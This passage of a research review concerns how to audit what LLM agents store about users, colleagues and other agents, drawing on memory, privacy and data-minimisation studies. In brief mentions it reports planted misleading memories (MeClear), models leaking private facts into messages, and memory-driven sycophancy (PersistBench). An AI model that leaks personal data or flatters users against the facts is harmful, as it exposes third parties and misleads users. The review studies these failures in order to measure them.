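V is the number of characters and E is the number of acquainted pairs. The 25 characters form 300 pairs, so the reported rise from 0.167 to 0.74 means the village went from 50 acquainted pairs to 222. The first 50 presumably came from the biographies the researchers had written.

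The agents invented only 6 of 453 answers, or 1.3%. A full round has 600 questions, so 453 is probably the number of "yes" answers in the second round. The 222 pairs of agents who knew of each other account for 444 of these, and the other nine would have come from agents who knew of someone who didn't know of them. If so, the check covered only claims to know someone, and it would have missed an error if Sam had met Latoya in the park and later denied knowing her. Agents did forget things in other interviews. Rajiv Patel had heard that Sam was running in the local election, but said he hadn't been following it closely.

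"Know of" is also easy to satisfy. According to his biography, John Lin knows of his neighbours Tamara Taylor and Carmen Ortiz but has never met them, so he could truthfully answer yes about both.

Even when an agent's memory supports its claim to know somebody, the rest of its answer may be wrong. Yuriko said that her neighbour Adam Smith had written *Wealth of Nations*, a fact about the eighteenth-century economist that the language model had learned in training. Isabella knew that Sam was a candidate but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which the two had never discussed. The 1.3% error rate therefore covers only claims to know somebody, and agents may have made more mistakes when they described the people they knew.

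These mistakes appeared in interviews, so they don't show that the memory streams contained false entries. But the villagers also talk to each other and remember what they hear. If Yuriko had told Tom about her neighbour Adam's famous book, Tom could have stored it as a fact about Adam, with a real conversation as its source.

### 707 edits in 22 days

In Smallville, software decides what goes into the memory stream, but OpenClaw agents choose what to write in their files. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave a group of these agents email accounts and access to the chat service Discord, then invited twenty researchers to interact with them over two weeks. At the start, the team gave the agents the names of people in the lab and told them to send each one a greeting. The agents recorded their actions in their memory logs, so they were probably keeping records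 about named people from the first days.

The Agents of Chaos file log, *How Three Bots Built Their Inner Lives* (2026), covers three of the project's agents, Ash, Doug and Mira. Over 22 days and 335 sessions, they made 707 edits to Markdown files. Only 71 (10%) were to MEMORY.md, the file meant for lasting facts. The rest were to files such as daily logs, task lists and essays, including a 13,000-word analysis of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An auditor who opened only MEMORY.md would miss the files that received the other 90% of the edits.

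One edit can replace a whole file or correct a single word, so edit totals don't measure the number of entries. They also don't show how many edits concerned a particular person or agent. The edit history is more useful to an auditor. According to Shapira and colleagues, the log shows the exact changes that Ash made to each file on each day. The finished file would show only the last version, but with a history like this an auditor can see when a sentence about a colleague first appeared and whether the agent later softened or removed it.

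In one of the published conversations, a researcher called Aditya spent about forty minutes in a group channel getting Ash to find his emails. Eight hours later, in a private channel, he asked whether Ash remembered the conversation. Ash said it didn't, and that it retained only what was in its memory files.

As in the search for background on Darren, this answer could mean that the store held no note or that a note never reached the model. The second is possible because OpenClaw apparently relied on the agent to follow an instruction to read its recent daily logs, and Shapira and colleagues describe their agents' memory between sessions as "fairly unreliable". Aditya then pasted in the old conversation, and Ash apologised for the mistakes it found there. If Ash saved a note about the incident at that point, the note was based on a transcript Aditya supplied, and an auditor would want to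 know that before relying on it.

### Fifty agents in ten identical worlds

Researchers need to run the same society more than once to find out whether particular agents keep choosing each other. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of a society of 50 agents, all from the same starting point and lasting about 700 hours in total. Each agent had a fixed persona (a written description of a character) and a memory that it wrote itself. The agents had no task and decided whom to contact. They could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces.

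In every run, the agents contacted many others at first and then concentrated on a few. Alisch and colleagues called a pair sustained if the two agents were in contact for at least seven hours in a row. An hour counted if either agent messaged or mentioned the other, or read something the other had written, so some of these relationships may have been one-sided. On average, 81 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each world became sustained.

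Twenty-three pairs of agents each became sustained in at least four of the ten worlds. Sociable agents have many partners and will sometimes meet the same one again by chance. To estimate how many pairs would recur this way, the researchers randomly reassigned partners while keeping each agent's number of partners the same. This produced an average of only 12.2 such pairs.

The agents' memories of each other can't explain why the same pairs recurred, because every world started afresh and no agent could carry a record of its partner from one world into the next. The pairs must have recurred because of something the worlds had in common, such as the personas or the language model. Memory may well help to keep a pair together after it has formed, but the repeated worlds are not evidence of that.

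Similar personalities did little to predict which pairs would last. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact became sustained at 1.24 times the average rate. However, how much the two agents said to each other in those hours was a better predictor, and adding their emotions and expressed traits hardly improved the prediction. The recurring pairs were specific to one set-up. In ten worlds with the same personas but a different model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, no pair became sustained in four or more worlds.

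### Exchanging two agents' memories

Alisch and colleagues tested the effect of memory more directly by giving one agent another's store. In a separate world, they added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then made copies of this agent and of twenty ordinary ones, exchanged either the memories or the personas, and gave the copies 40 tasks. They used the answers to calculate 105 measures of behaviour and each agent's distance from the centre of the ordinary group.

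The ordinary agents had an average distance of 0.187 and the authoritarian agent 0.898. Ordinary agents that kept their own personas but received the authoritarian agent's memory averaged 0.604. The share of the way that they had moved towards the donor was therefore

(0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) ≈ 0.59

or about 60%. The same calculation gives about 53% for agents that kept their memories and received the authoritarian persona instead. What an agent had written down thus affected its behaviour at least as much as the description of who it was supposed to be.

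This result doesn't isolate the effect of partner records, because the researchers moved the agent's whole memory, which can also contain its plans, its opinions and its account of itself. The same authoritarian agent was also the donor in all twenty cases, and its memory may have had an unusually strong effect.

A smaller experiment is more relevant to what agents record about their partners. The researchers swapped the memories and conversation histories of two ordinary agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, who had different regular partners. They left the agents' personas unchanged and ran the world for another 24 hours. With her own memory, Jacquelynn sent 53 messages to particular agents, all of them to her usual partner. With Leonard's memory, she sent 1,148, of which 37% went to Leonard's regular partners and 10% to her own.

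Leonard's partner Mary, whose own memory was unaltered, behaved as if she had noticed the difference. In the unaltered run she sent Leonard 574 messages. After the exchange she sent him none and sent 30 to Jacquelynn, who now had his memory.

Even after receiving Jacquelynn's memory, Leonard sent all 272 of his messages to Mary. His account on the public feed still followed hers, so he kept seeing her posts and replying to them. A list of followed accounts is also a kind of record of an agent's partners, and an auditor who read only Leonard's memory would miss it.

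The exchange still can't show which entries mattered, because it transferred the agents' conversation histories along with their memories, and Alisch and colleagues don't report what the agents had written about their partners. Removing only Leonard's entries about Mary and rerunning the same day would be a much cleaner test.

### Saved scores for six agents

Chu and colleagues gave their six agents a store of consultation statistics. The store contains almost nothing except partner records, so changing it tests those records alone. The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that each require information from two passages. Each agent received one passage per question. The same two agents always got the passages with the evidence, and the other four got irrelevant ones, but nobody told the group which two had the evidence.

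Each agent revised its answer three times per question. After each revision, software compared the result with the correct answer and updated its statistics on the agent consulted. The agents worked through 40 questions in this way, then answered another 40 under one of three conditions:

- Fresh: the software starts again with no statistics.
- Saved: it reloads the statistics from the first 40 questions.
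- Shuffled: it reloads them but attaches each agent's five records about its peers to the wrong peers.

As a control, the shuffled condition attaches saved statistics to the wrong agents. If the statistics help simply because they give the selection algorithm something to start from, they should still help in this condition.

Chu and colleagues repeated the experiment 12 times with each of two models. The table compares the saved condition with the fresh one. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, roughly the effects compatible with the data. "Lost reward" is how much reward an agent missed by not always choosing the peer that proved most useful on average. The answer score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, from 0 to 100.

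| Saved compared with fresh | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of another agent with evidence | +4.88 points (0.77 to 9.00) | +4.09 points (1.80 to 6.37) |
| Lost reward | −7.4% (−12.8 to −2.1) | −6.0% (−11.5 to −0.5) |
| Final answer score | −1.26 points (−3.15 to +0.62) | +0.23 points (−0.57 to +1.04) |

The saved statistics improved the agents' choices of whom to consult. With Qwen, the statistics helped only when they belonged to the right peers. Total lost reward was 49.4 in the saved condition and 53.3 in both the fresh and shuffled conditions. Gemma's results were in the same direction, but the interval for the difference between saved and shuffled included zero.

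The shuffle was also incomplete, so its results may understate how much identity matters. Of 144 records about agents with evidence, 47 were still about an agent with evidence after the shuffle. About half of these were probably the agents' records about themselves, which the researchers deliberately left in place. The others had moved from one agent with evidence to the other.

### Why "no detected gain" doesn't mean "no gain"

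The bottom row of the table shows no clear improvement in the agents' answers. Both intervals include zero, but also effects that a developer might care about. Gemma's average score in the fresh condition was only 14.9, so a gain of 1.04 points would be a relative improvement of about 7%. Qwen's interval allows a smaller gain and a much larger loss. With 12 repetitions on one fixed set of questions, the experiment can't distinguish between a gain, a loss and no effect.

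Any gain is also likely to be small, because consulting a peer helps an agent only if the peer's answer is better and the agent adopts it. With saved statistics, Qwen agents that consulted a peer found a better answer 20.9% of the time, up from 18.7% without them. When the two answers differed, the agent switched to the peer's answer in about a quarter of cases. If agents adopted better answers at that rate, saved statistics would lead to an extra correction in about 0.6% of consultations. The agents saw only each other's short answers, not the passages behind them, so they had little basis for deciding whom to believe. Saved statistics might be more useful in a system where agents can explain their answers.

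Old statistics can also become misleading. In another experiment, with a smaller model, Chu and colleagues gave the evidence to two different agents after the first 40 questions. Agents with saved statistics then scored 1.50 points lower than agents that started afresh (interval −2.79 to −0.20). When the evidence stayed where it was, the difference was only 0.11 points. This suggests that outdated partner records did some harm, but the support is weak because the researchers had chosen in advance to compare those two differences, and the interval for that comparison (−3.50 to +0.73) includes zero.

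These records contain only numbers, so an audit that searched only for text would miss them. For each pair of agents, the store holds a table of 81 numbers, a list of nine more, a count and an average. Including each agent's record about itself, there are 36 records with 3,312 numbers in total. An auditor could interpret them by giving the selection algorithm the same situation for every peer and comparing the rewards it predicts.

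Putting such numbers into words might not make them more useful to the agents. During the first 40 questions, the researchers also showed the language model the statistics and asked it whose answer to read. Qwen lost 54.8 in reward, about the same as when it chose at random (54.4) and much more than the algorithm lost (41.7).

### Descriptions that would suit any partner

The shuffled statistics tested whether a record was really about the agent it named. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, asked a similar question about the words that partners share. In their game, two players see the same board of 20 abstract shapes, and one describes a target for the other to find. When people play repeatedly, they develop nicknames. A shape that begins as "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" soon becomes "the dinosaur", and a new partner might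 not know which shape that is.

The researchers compared 42 pairs of people with 45 pairs of agents running on GPT-5, a model from August 2025. The agents could see everything from earlier in their game, including the images. The agents found the target in 95% of rounds, compared with 99.8% for people. Based on the published totals, the agents used about 129 words per round and the people used 21. The agents' descriptions were long from the first round and stayed long.

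Partners in the agent pairs used nearly the same words as each other. To check whether this was a shared language they had built up together, Wang and colleagues created artificial pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from another pair in which the players discussed the same shape at a similar point in the game. Both players in an artificial pair had experience with the shape, but not with each other.

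Among people, vocabulary overlap was clearly higher between real partners than in artificial pairs, and the gap grew as the game went on. The agents showed no statistically detectable difference, though their overlap in artificial pairs was already close to the maximum, which left real partners little room to score higher. But the agents also failed to shorten their descriptions, which supports the conclusion that they succeeded without any conventions specific to their partner.

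These agents' history with their partners was in the model's input, not in a store that was kept after the game. The re-pairing method would still be useful for auditing memory stores. An auditor could replace the partner's name in an agent's statement with another partner's and check whether the statement still seems true. In one of the Smallville interviews, Abigail said that "Rajiv Patel is an incredible person", which the polite Smallville agents might have said of anyone in the village. She also said that he was enthusiastic about projects involving poetry and artwork, which would be wrong about most of his neighbours. An auditor who found both statements in a store would learn much about Rajiv only from the second.

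### Rating a partner's warmth and competence

Some developers want agents to keep much richer descriptions of their partners. In *Explicit Trait Inference for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Abdurahman, Ishii and colleagues, 2026), agents rated each partner from 1 to 7 on eight traits. Four fall under what psychologists call warmth (goal alignment, collaboration, trustworthiness and maliciousness) and four under competence (ability, reliability, adaptability and efficiency). The agent adds brief evidence for each rating, and the profile becomes part of its input for the next decision. As Chu and colleagues note, agents can also reuse a finished profile in later interactions, which makes it a lasting partner record.

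Abdurahman and colleagues first tested the method in two games where players do well by predicting each other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner. In the Stag Hunt, both get the highest reward if they cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone does worse than one who plays safe. The agent's partner was a simple program with two settings, the probability that it would choose to cooperate and the probability that it would carry out its choice successfully. The researchers therefore knew the partner's true settings, just as they would know the facts about an invented user.

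Each game lasted 50 rounds. A second group of agents saw the same history and was told to reason about it, but didn't write a profile. The researchers regularly asked both groups whether the opponent was cooperative and competent, and scored the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, profiles raised the score for cooperation from 0.43 to 0.73 and for competence from 0.69 to 0.89. In the Stag Hunt, agents without profiles fell 65% short of the best possible payoff, compared with 15% for agents with them. The scores for cooperation and competence come from separate questions, so they don't show how accurate the eight ratings in the profiles were.

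The profiles clearly helped, but the games didn't require anything so elaborate. The opponent was a program that drew each move independently at random, so a tally such as "chose to cooperate in 42 of 50 rounds, succeeded in 44" would contain everything an agent could learn from the history about the program's two settings. A rating for maliciousness adds only a motive, which the program didn't have. The comparison shows that agents do better when they write down a judgement of their partner, but it doesn't show that the judgement has to be about character.

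Richer profiles may be more useful in realistic teamwork, where one colleague is capable but unhelpful and another is willing but keeps making mistakes. Abdurahman and colleagues report improvements of 3% to 29% on more complex group tasks. They also found that generic profiles brought little benefit, unlike informative ones. A description that would suit any partner is therefore probably unnecessary.

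None of these researchers sorted the agents' records about one another by whether the task needed them. That question matters because the same form would work just as well for people, though it may seem less pressing when the partner is a program with two settings. An assistant that used the form for Dana's colleagues would rate their maliciousness from 1 to 7 even if its task was only to book a meeting.

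## Testing whether a record is needed for the task

An auditor has to define what makes a record necessary before calling it excessive. The simplest standard is that a task needs a record if the agent does the task better with it. An auditor could instead require that the agent's use of the record fit the norms under which the person shared the information, or that the person would expect the agent to keep it.

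An experiment can measure performance directly, but judging a record only by performance leaves out how sensitive it is. The note about Dana's anxiety would pass even if it only saved her one rescheduled call a year. A record can also change what an agent does without clearly helping, as the saved scores did in Chu and colleagues' experiment.

### Norms of sharing

Contextual integrity is the theory that privacy depends on the norms of each setting. Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that people should gather and pass on information only in ways that suit the context it belongs to. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that norms of appropriateness govern what people reveal in a setting. For example, a patient tells a doctor about their physical condition but not their salary. Norms of distribution govern where the information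 may go next.

Using the name of Dana's husband to keep their Thursday dinner free fits her reason for mentioning him. Telling her accountant that she can't meet on Thursday because she is having dinner with her husband probably doesn't, even if it makes the refusal sound friendlier.

A record can therefore be relevant to a request even when the agent shouldn't use it. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant to forget some details about a phone battery, then asks which phone details it can still use. The battery record closely matches the question, but the agent doesn't have permission to use it.

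Permission is also harder to judge than relevance. Two annotators labelled 207 pairs of records and queries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, they scored 0.81 on whether the record was relevant but only 0.08 on whether a policy prohibited its use. The second figure is unreliable because prohibited uses were rare in the sample, but an auditor who applies this standard should still have more than one person label the records.

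### What users expect an assistant to keep

Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 Chinese chatbot users aged 19 to 27 for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025). The participants were generally happy for an assistant to remember material for their work, such as coding formats and writing conventions. They wanted to keep bank card numbers, unpublished research, political views and home addresses out of its memory.

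One participant hoped that an assistant would remember "needed knowledge" but not habits or personal ways of speaking, which would exclude the record of Dana's curt replies. Inferences also bothered people. One compared them to "running naked", and another wanted to be able to see and delete what the system had inferred.

Some interview participants believed that a chatbot's memory lasted only for one conversation. If an auditor used their expectations as the standard, every record kept about them would count as excessive, so the auditor would have to explain how the memory works before asking people what they expect. Expectations can also become too permissive. If assistants record people's moods for long enough, users may come to expect it, but that wouldn't make the records any more useful.

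The participants also disagreed with one another. One rejected memory altogether, while another wanted an assistant to remember what they had confided to it. The study had 18 participants, most of them young and highly educated, so it can show that such views exist but not how common they are.

### Data minimisation

Article 5(1)(c) of the GDPR, the European data protection law, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing, a principle called data minimisation. The UK has kept the same wording, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that an organisation must first be clear about why it needs the data. What is necessary can differ between people. In one of the ICO's examples, a recruitment agency sends every applicant the same questions about health conditions. The answers matter for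 certain manual jobs, but they are excessive for someone applying to work in an office.

The European Commission advises organisations to process personal data only where they can't reasonably do the job in another way. This makes data minimisation stricter than the performance standard. Even if the assistant schedules better with the note about Dana's anxiety than with no note, the auditor still has to ask whether a less revealing entry, such as "Keep fifteen minutes free before meetings", would work equally well.

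The ICO's guidance on opinions is useful for inferred traits. A record should make clear that it contains an opinion, not a fact, and should give enough context to interpret it, such as the date and who formed the opinion. "Dana replies curtly when annoyed" isn't marked as an opinion and lacks this context.

Applied to Dana's four records, the standards give different verdicts:

| Record | Better performance | Norms of sharing | Dana's expectations | Data minimisation |
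|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers mornings | Yes | Fits any booking | Expected | Keep |
| Anxious before meetings | Only if the assistant uses it to space out meetings | Fits private planning, not messages to colleagues | Probably unexpected, as she never said it | Replace with "Keep fifteen minutes free" |
| Husband's name | Only if the assistant has to identify or invite him | Fits an invitation to him, not a message to her accountant | Probably expected | Replace with "family" unless the assistant needs his name |
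| Replies curtly when annoyed | Possibly, if it makes the assistant check for mistakes | Unclear | Unexpected | Probably delete |

These verdicts are judgements, and another auditor might change several of them. The expectations column covers only Dana's expectations, although her husband might be surprised that the assistant knows his name.

### Running a task with and without the record

The performance column need not rest on guesswork. A removal test compares how well an agent does the same task with and without a particular record. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Is This Memory Useful For?*, define the effect of a memory m on a later task t as

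ΔU(m, t) = R(t with m) − R(t without m)

R is the reward for the agent's answer, which in their main experiment was 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. A positive ΔU means that the memory helped, and a negative one means that it hurt. The test works as follows:

1. A writer turns a past experience into a memory without seeing the later task. If it could see the task, it could simply copy the answer into the memory, and the test would show only that a model can find an answer someone has left for it.
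2. A language model does the task with four unrelated memories in its input.
3. The model does the task again with the same four memories plus m.
4. Software scores both answers and subtracts.

Both inputs include the same four unrelated memories, so they differ only in m. Without those four memories, the comparison would be between some context and none.

The memories in this study came from web pages that agents had visited. In the paper's hypothetical example, an agent visits a page that shows a project's budget, and someone later asks what the budget was. The researchers tested 1,157 pairs, each matching one of 60 memories with a question. In some pairs, the memory contained the answer. For comparison, they also paired each memory with similar questions that it didn't appear to answer, and with questions picked at random.

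| Question paired with the memory | Correct without the memory | Average ΔU |
|---|---|---|
| Memory contains the answer | 11.5% | +0.35 |
| Similar question, no answer detected in the memory | 14.4% | +0.03 |
| Random question | 20.5% | +0.06 |

The study's main result is the difference between the first two groups, calculated within each memory and then averaged over the memories. The difference is +0.33, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.46. A large difference is expected when some memories contain the answer, so this result mainly shows that the test can detect a useful memory. I would not have predicted from this difference that the model failed in 54% of the cases where the answer was in its input.

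 A ΔU of zero can therefore mean that the model overlooked a useful record, not that the record was useless.

Inserting almost anything can change an answer. When the researchers added a memory to a randomly chosen question, 11.8% of the wrong answers became right and 14.5% of the right answers became wrong. Some of these memories contained the answer, so the rates probably overstate the effect of distraction. Moving a memory to a different place in the input also changed 10% of the labels "helped", "unchanged" and "hurt". The main difference stayed positive when the researchers repeated the test in a new session with new positions (+0.50) and with a different model (+0.60). Averages over many memories are therefore more reliable than the result for any one pair of memory and question, which is a problem for an auditor who needs to judge a single record.

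Using this test on partner records goes beyond what Yang and colleagues studied. Their memories were long, with a median of about 7,300 tokens per page visit across the whole collection, and their questions had answers that software could check. A partner record such as "Dana prefers mornings" is a single sentence, and it affects which of several acceptable times the assistant suggests. The memories also had no measurable effect on the coding tasks they tried, so the size of the effect depends on the kind of task.

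### Dana's mornings and Dana's anxiety

Suppose an auditor takes ten of Dana's scheduling requests and counts a success whenever she would accept the first time offered. With neither record in its input, the assistant succeeds on six. With the record about mornings it succeeds on nine, and with the record about anxiety it still succeeds on six. The average effects are

mornings: 9/10 − 6/10 = +0.3

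anxiety: 6/10 − 6/10 = 0

By the performance standard, the assistant needs the first record and not the second. But ten requests are too few to be sure. If three results changed and each was equally likely to change in either direction, all three would be improvements one time in eight. The web-page study gives another reason for caution. At its rates for random memories, inserting an irrelevant record would change about 1.3 of the ten results:

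4 × 0.118 + 6 × 0.145 ≈ 1.3

The auditor should use more requests and vary the record's position. They should also try an irrelevant sentence of the same length, such as "Dana's office has blue chairs", to measure how much any extra sentence changes the results. The web-page study didn't include such a comparison.

The zero for anxiety also depends on what counts as success. If Dana wants time to prepare, the auditor could count only bookings that leave a gap beforehand. Suppose the anxiety record then raises successes from six to eight, and so does "Keep fifteen minutes free before meetings". The anxiety record now passes the performance standard but fails data minimisation, because the less revealing entry is equally effective.

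### When two records say the same thing

Suppose the store contains both "Dana prefers mornings" and "Book Dana's calls before noon", and the assistant succeeds on nine requests. If the auditor removes either record, the assistant still succeeds on nine because it can use the other. Each record therefore gets a ΔU of zero, but an auditor who deleted both on that basis would reduce the successes to six.

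The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, avoids this. It adds the records one at a time, notes how much each one improves the result when it arrives, and averages over every possible order:

| Order | Gain from "prefers mornings" | Gain from "before noon" |
|---|---|---|
| "Prefers mornings" first | 3 | 0 |
| "Before noon" first | 0 | 3 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

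The two values add up to the three extra successes. With three equivalent records, each would get a value of 1.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MeClear*, prove the corresponding result for harmful memories and test it. In one case, the user's friend John was in Italy in December 2023, but the researchers planted two differently worded memories that put the trip in January. Removing either one left the other to mislead the agent. Across 285 cases with such pairs, removing one memory at a time identified 12.3% of the planted memories, while estimating Shapley values identified 83.2%.

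The method takes a lot of computation because the number of possible orders grows very quickly. Five records can be ordered in 120 ways, and ten in more than 3.6 million. MeClear uses a random sample of 16 orders and includes only the few memories retrieved for a question.

A positive Shapley value also doesn't mean the task needs the record. Both of Dana's records score 1.5, yet the assistant doesn't need both. The auditor should delete one and repeat the removal test on the other, which would then score +0.3.

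### Why the agent's own logs aren't enough

Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, proves that if a system retrieves the same number of records every time, as many do, a record's value cannot be estimated from the agent's ordinary history of which records it retrieved and whether it succeeded. Such an estimate would have taken much less work than testing the record directly.

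Suppose Dana's assistant always retrieves two records and succeeds 90% of the time. It might succeed 50% of the time with no records, with each record adding 20 percentage points, or it might succeed 90% of the time anyway. The log would look the same in both cases, however long it gets. It may show that one record helps more than another, but it can't show whether either one improves the success rate.

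Behnam checked 55 configurations of fourteen standard memory benchmarks and found none in which the log was enough to determine the value of even one memory. On one collection of questions, varying the number of memories retrieved and deliberately including relevant ones that the system had rarely retrieved raised the share of memories with a determinable value from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points. This method changes what the agent sees, so it is also an experiment.

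An auditor also cannot treat frequent retrieval as evidence that a record is needed. An assistant could retrieve the note on Dana's anxiety every time it makes a booking, even if the note never helps it choose a better time.

### A useless record may prove useful later

A serious objection to removal tests is that they can include only tasks the auditor has thought of, and nobody knows everything Dana will ask for next year. In the web-page study, 165 memories contained a specific answer to at least one of 75 questions, and 119 of them answered only one. A record can make no difference to nearly every task tested and still be needed for a later one.

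One reply is to declare the purpose in advance and judge records against it. The ICO says organisations must not collect personal data "on the off-chance" that it might be useful, but it allows them to hold data for foreseeable events that may never happen. An employer can keep the blood groups of workers who do hazardous jobs in case of an accident, but not those of other workers. By the same reasoning, an assistant that books restaurants could keep a record of a severe allergy even if the allergy hasn't come up for a year.

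The weakness of this reply is that a company can declare a purpose as broad as "to personalise every answer". An auditor can state a narrower purpose, such as scheduling, and report which records only the broader purpose would justify.

The auditor can also sample tasks from Dana's past requests. This helps estimate how often a record is useful, but small samples can miss rare uses. If a record helps with one request in 50, a random sample of 20 requests has about a two-thirds chance of including no request where it helps (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67). It takes about 150 requests to reduce that chance to 5%. The auditor should also consider how much is at stake, since an allergy that matters once in 500 meals is still worth recording.

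Finally, a record can have an expiry date. One participant in Zhang, Ma and colleagues' interviews wanted a "timed deletion function", and the ICO tells organisations to review what they hold periodically and delete what they no longer need. If the note about Dana's anxiety hasn't improved a booking in six months, the assistant could delete it. Deleting a stated preference by mistake does little harm, because Dana can repeat it. Deleting a record of something like a disability does more, because people may be tired of explaining it.

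### Useful facts in the wrong place

A removal test on scheduling tasks would also miss any harm that a record does in other tasks. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around contextual integrity to measure such harm. The researchers invented ten users with an average of 147 personal facts each and asked models to write messages for them to people such as doctors, landlords and employers. One of these users, Douglas Perry, has mild hypertension, which belongs in a message to his doctor but not in one to his financial adviser.

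GPT-5 played three people with different attitudes to privacy and labelled which facts each message needed and which were inappropriate. To find the obvious cases, the researchers kept a label only if all three agreed every time. For an average message, this left about 7 facts to share, 84 to withhold and 56 (more than a third) with no clear answer.

The researchers then had each model attempt every message five times and counted the share of facts it revealed at least once where it shouldn't have. The rate ranged from 14.8% for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. But GPT-4o also included the smallest share of the facts that a message needed, at 44%. GPT-5 revealed 0.1% of the facts after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks and 25.1% when it attempted each task five times. The paper's examples of failures include a message that gave a human resources department the number of a divorce case, and one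 that told a landlord about a suspended nursing licence.

In one experiment, the researchers kept the number of necessary facts in GPT-5's memory constant and gradually added inappropriate ones. Violations rose steadily as these excess records were added, but the messages did not become more complete.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and training can reduce the problem. *It Takes Two* (2026) reports that special training cut a small model's violations on the same benchmark from about 26% to below 5%. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the benchmark because many of its memories depend on one another and much of the released data lacks labels. Some of the missing labels may be for the undecided facts. Dependence between memories is also a problem for removal tests. If one record gives a person's name and the next calls him "he", deleting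 the first can make the second unintelligible.

*PersistBench* covers a different kind of misuse, in which the assistant brings an irrelevant memory into its reply to the user. In 200 of its test cases, a memory from one part of the user's life can distort an answer about another, and the median failure rate across 18 models was 53%. In 200 more, a remembered belief can lead the model to agree with the user when it should answer objectively, and the median failure rate was 97.8%. Another 100 cases check whether the model uses a memory when it should, and the median failure rate was 16.5%.

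The first two rates are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that caused failures, and counted a case as failed if any of three answers was bad. The comparison between defences is more informative. When they allowed only memories above a certain similarity to the question, the failure rate for irrelevant memories fell from 50% to 0%, and for excessive agreement from 88% to 14%. But the rate of failure to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, so a filter that strict protects the user mainly by preventing the agent from using its memory.

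Both benchmarks supply the memories and test how models use them, so a failure doesn't prove that the record should never have been stored. For example, Douglas's doctor does need to know about his hypertension. Checking each record individually also isn't enough, because entries that are harmless alone can reveal a secret together, as *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* shows.

An auditor of Dana's assistant could therefore test each record on two sets of tasks, bookings that it might improve and messages in which it shouldn't appear. If the anxiety note improves none of the bookings and appears in two of ten messages to her colleagues, the case for deleting it is strong under every standard. If it improves three bookings and appears in one message, the auditor has to decide whether the more convenient meetings are worth the embarrassing email, and Dana is probably the best person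 to ask.

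## How an audit can be automated

Dana's four records take a minute to read, but A-Mem's stores in Ma and colleagues' study averaged 109 entries per invented user, and Garimella had 12,112 entries from real people. At that scale, software has to do most of the reading. An automated audit could have seven steps. Researchers have carried out parts of most of them, though on different stores and for different purposes. The last column lists proposals that go beyond the studies discussed so far, although somebody may have tried them elsewhere.

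| Step | Who has done it | What is still a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copy every store and its write log | Dash and colleagues, for ChatGPT's saved memories | Copying every kind of store that one agent uses |
| 2. Match names and identifiers to partners | Garimella, in part: he flagged entries that identify third parties | Grouping all the entries about one person |
| 3. Split entries into single claims | – | The whole step |
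| 4. Label each claim's kind and source | Dash and colleagues, for whole entries | Labelling single claims |
| 5. Test whether the task needs it | Yang and colleagues, for memories of web pages | Testing partner records |
| 6. Combine the results by partner | Garimella, for account holders | Doing the same for third parties and other agents |
| 7. Compare partners with one another | – | The whole step |

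### Turning a store into a list of claims

The copy has to stay fixed while the auditor works on it. Before pairing any memory with a task, Yang and colleagues wrote their set of memories once and computed its hash, a short code that changes if the text changes. Anyone who repeats the audit can use the hash to confirm that they have the same store.

The auditor needs the write log because systems differ in how they treat old entries. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system called Kumiho, which keeps every past revision and uses tags to mark the active one. Software that ignored the tags would count Dana's old job and her new job as two current facts. An entry can also remain after the conversation it came from is gone, so the software should list entries whose source is missing.

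Logging what the agent retrieved and did also helps. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* recorded the store, the retrieved entries and the final action in every test, and used these records to locate each error. If the store no longer showed whether the user had accepted a proposal, the error was in writing to the store. If the store showed it but the retrieved entries didn't, the error was in retrieval. If the model had the information and still chose wrongly, the error was in the action.

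Simple text search isn't enough to match names to partners. Dana's store might refer to one colleague as "Sam", "her manager" and an email address, and it might also mention a nephew called Sam. If the software merges the two Sams, it will treat the nephew's asthma as a health record about her manager, and the audit will report an excess record that doesn't exist. A person should therefore review uncertain matches.

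Entries should be split into separate claims because one entry can contain several kinds of information. "Dana is anxious before meetings and prefers mornings because her husband does the school run" contains a feeling, a preference and a fact about a third party. A single label for the whole entry would hide at least one of these. But splitting can change the meaning, for example by turning "Dana may be anxious" into "Dana is anxious", so every claim should keep a pointer to the original wording.

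To have a claim labelled, the auditor gives it to a model judge with the definitions and the relevant conversation. Dash and colleagues required GPT-4o to copy out the exact words that contained personal information, and for mental states they also had it review its own categories in a second pass. Software can check whether the copied words occur in the entry, which would catch an invented quotation but not a wrong label.

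### Choosing which records to test

The removal test is easy to automate but needs many runs. With 109 records and 20 tasks, the auditor would run each task once with no records and once with each record, for a total of 2,200 runs.

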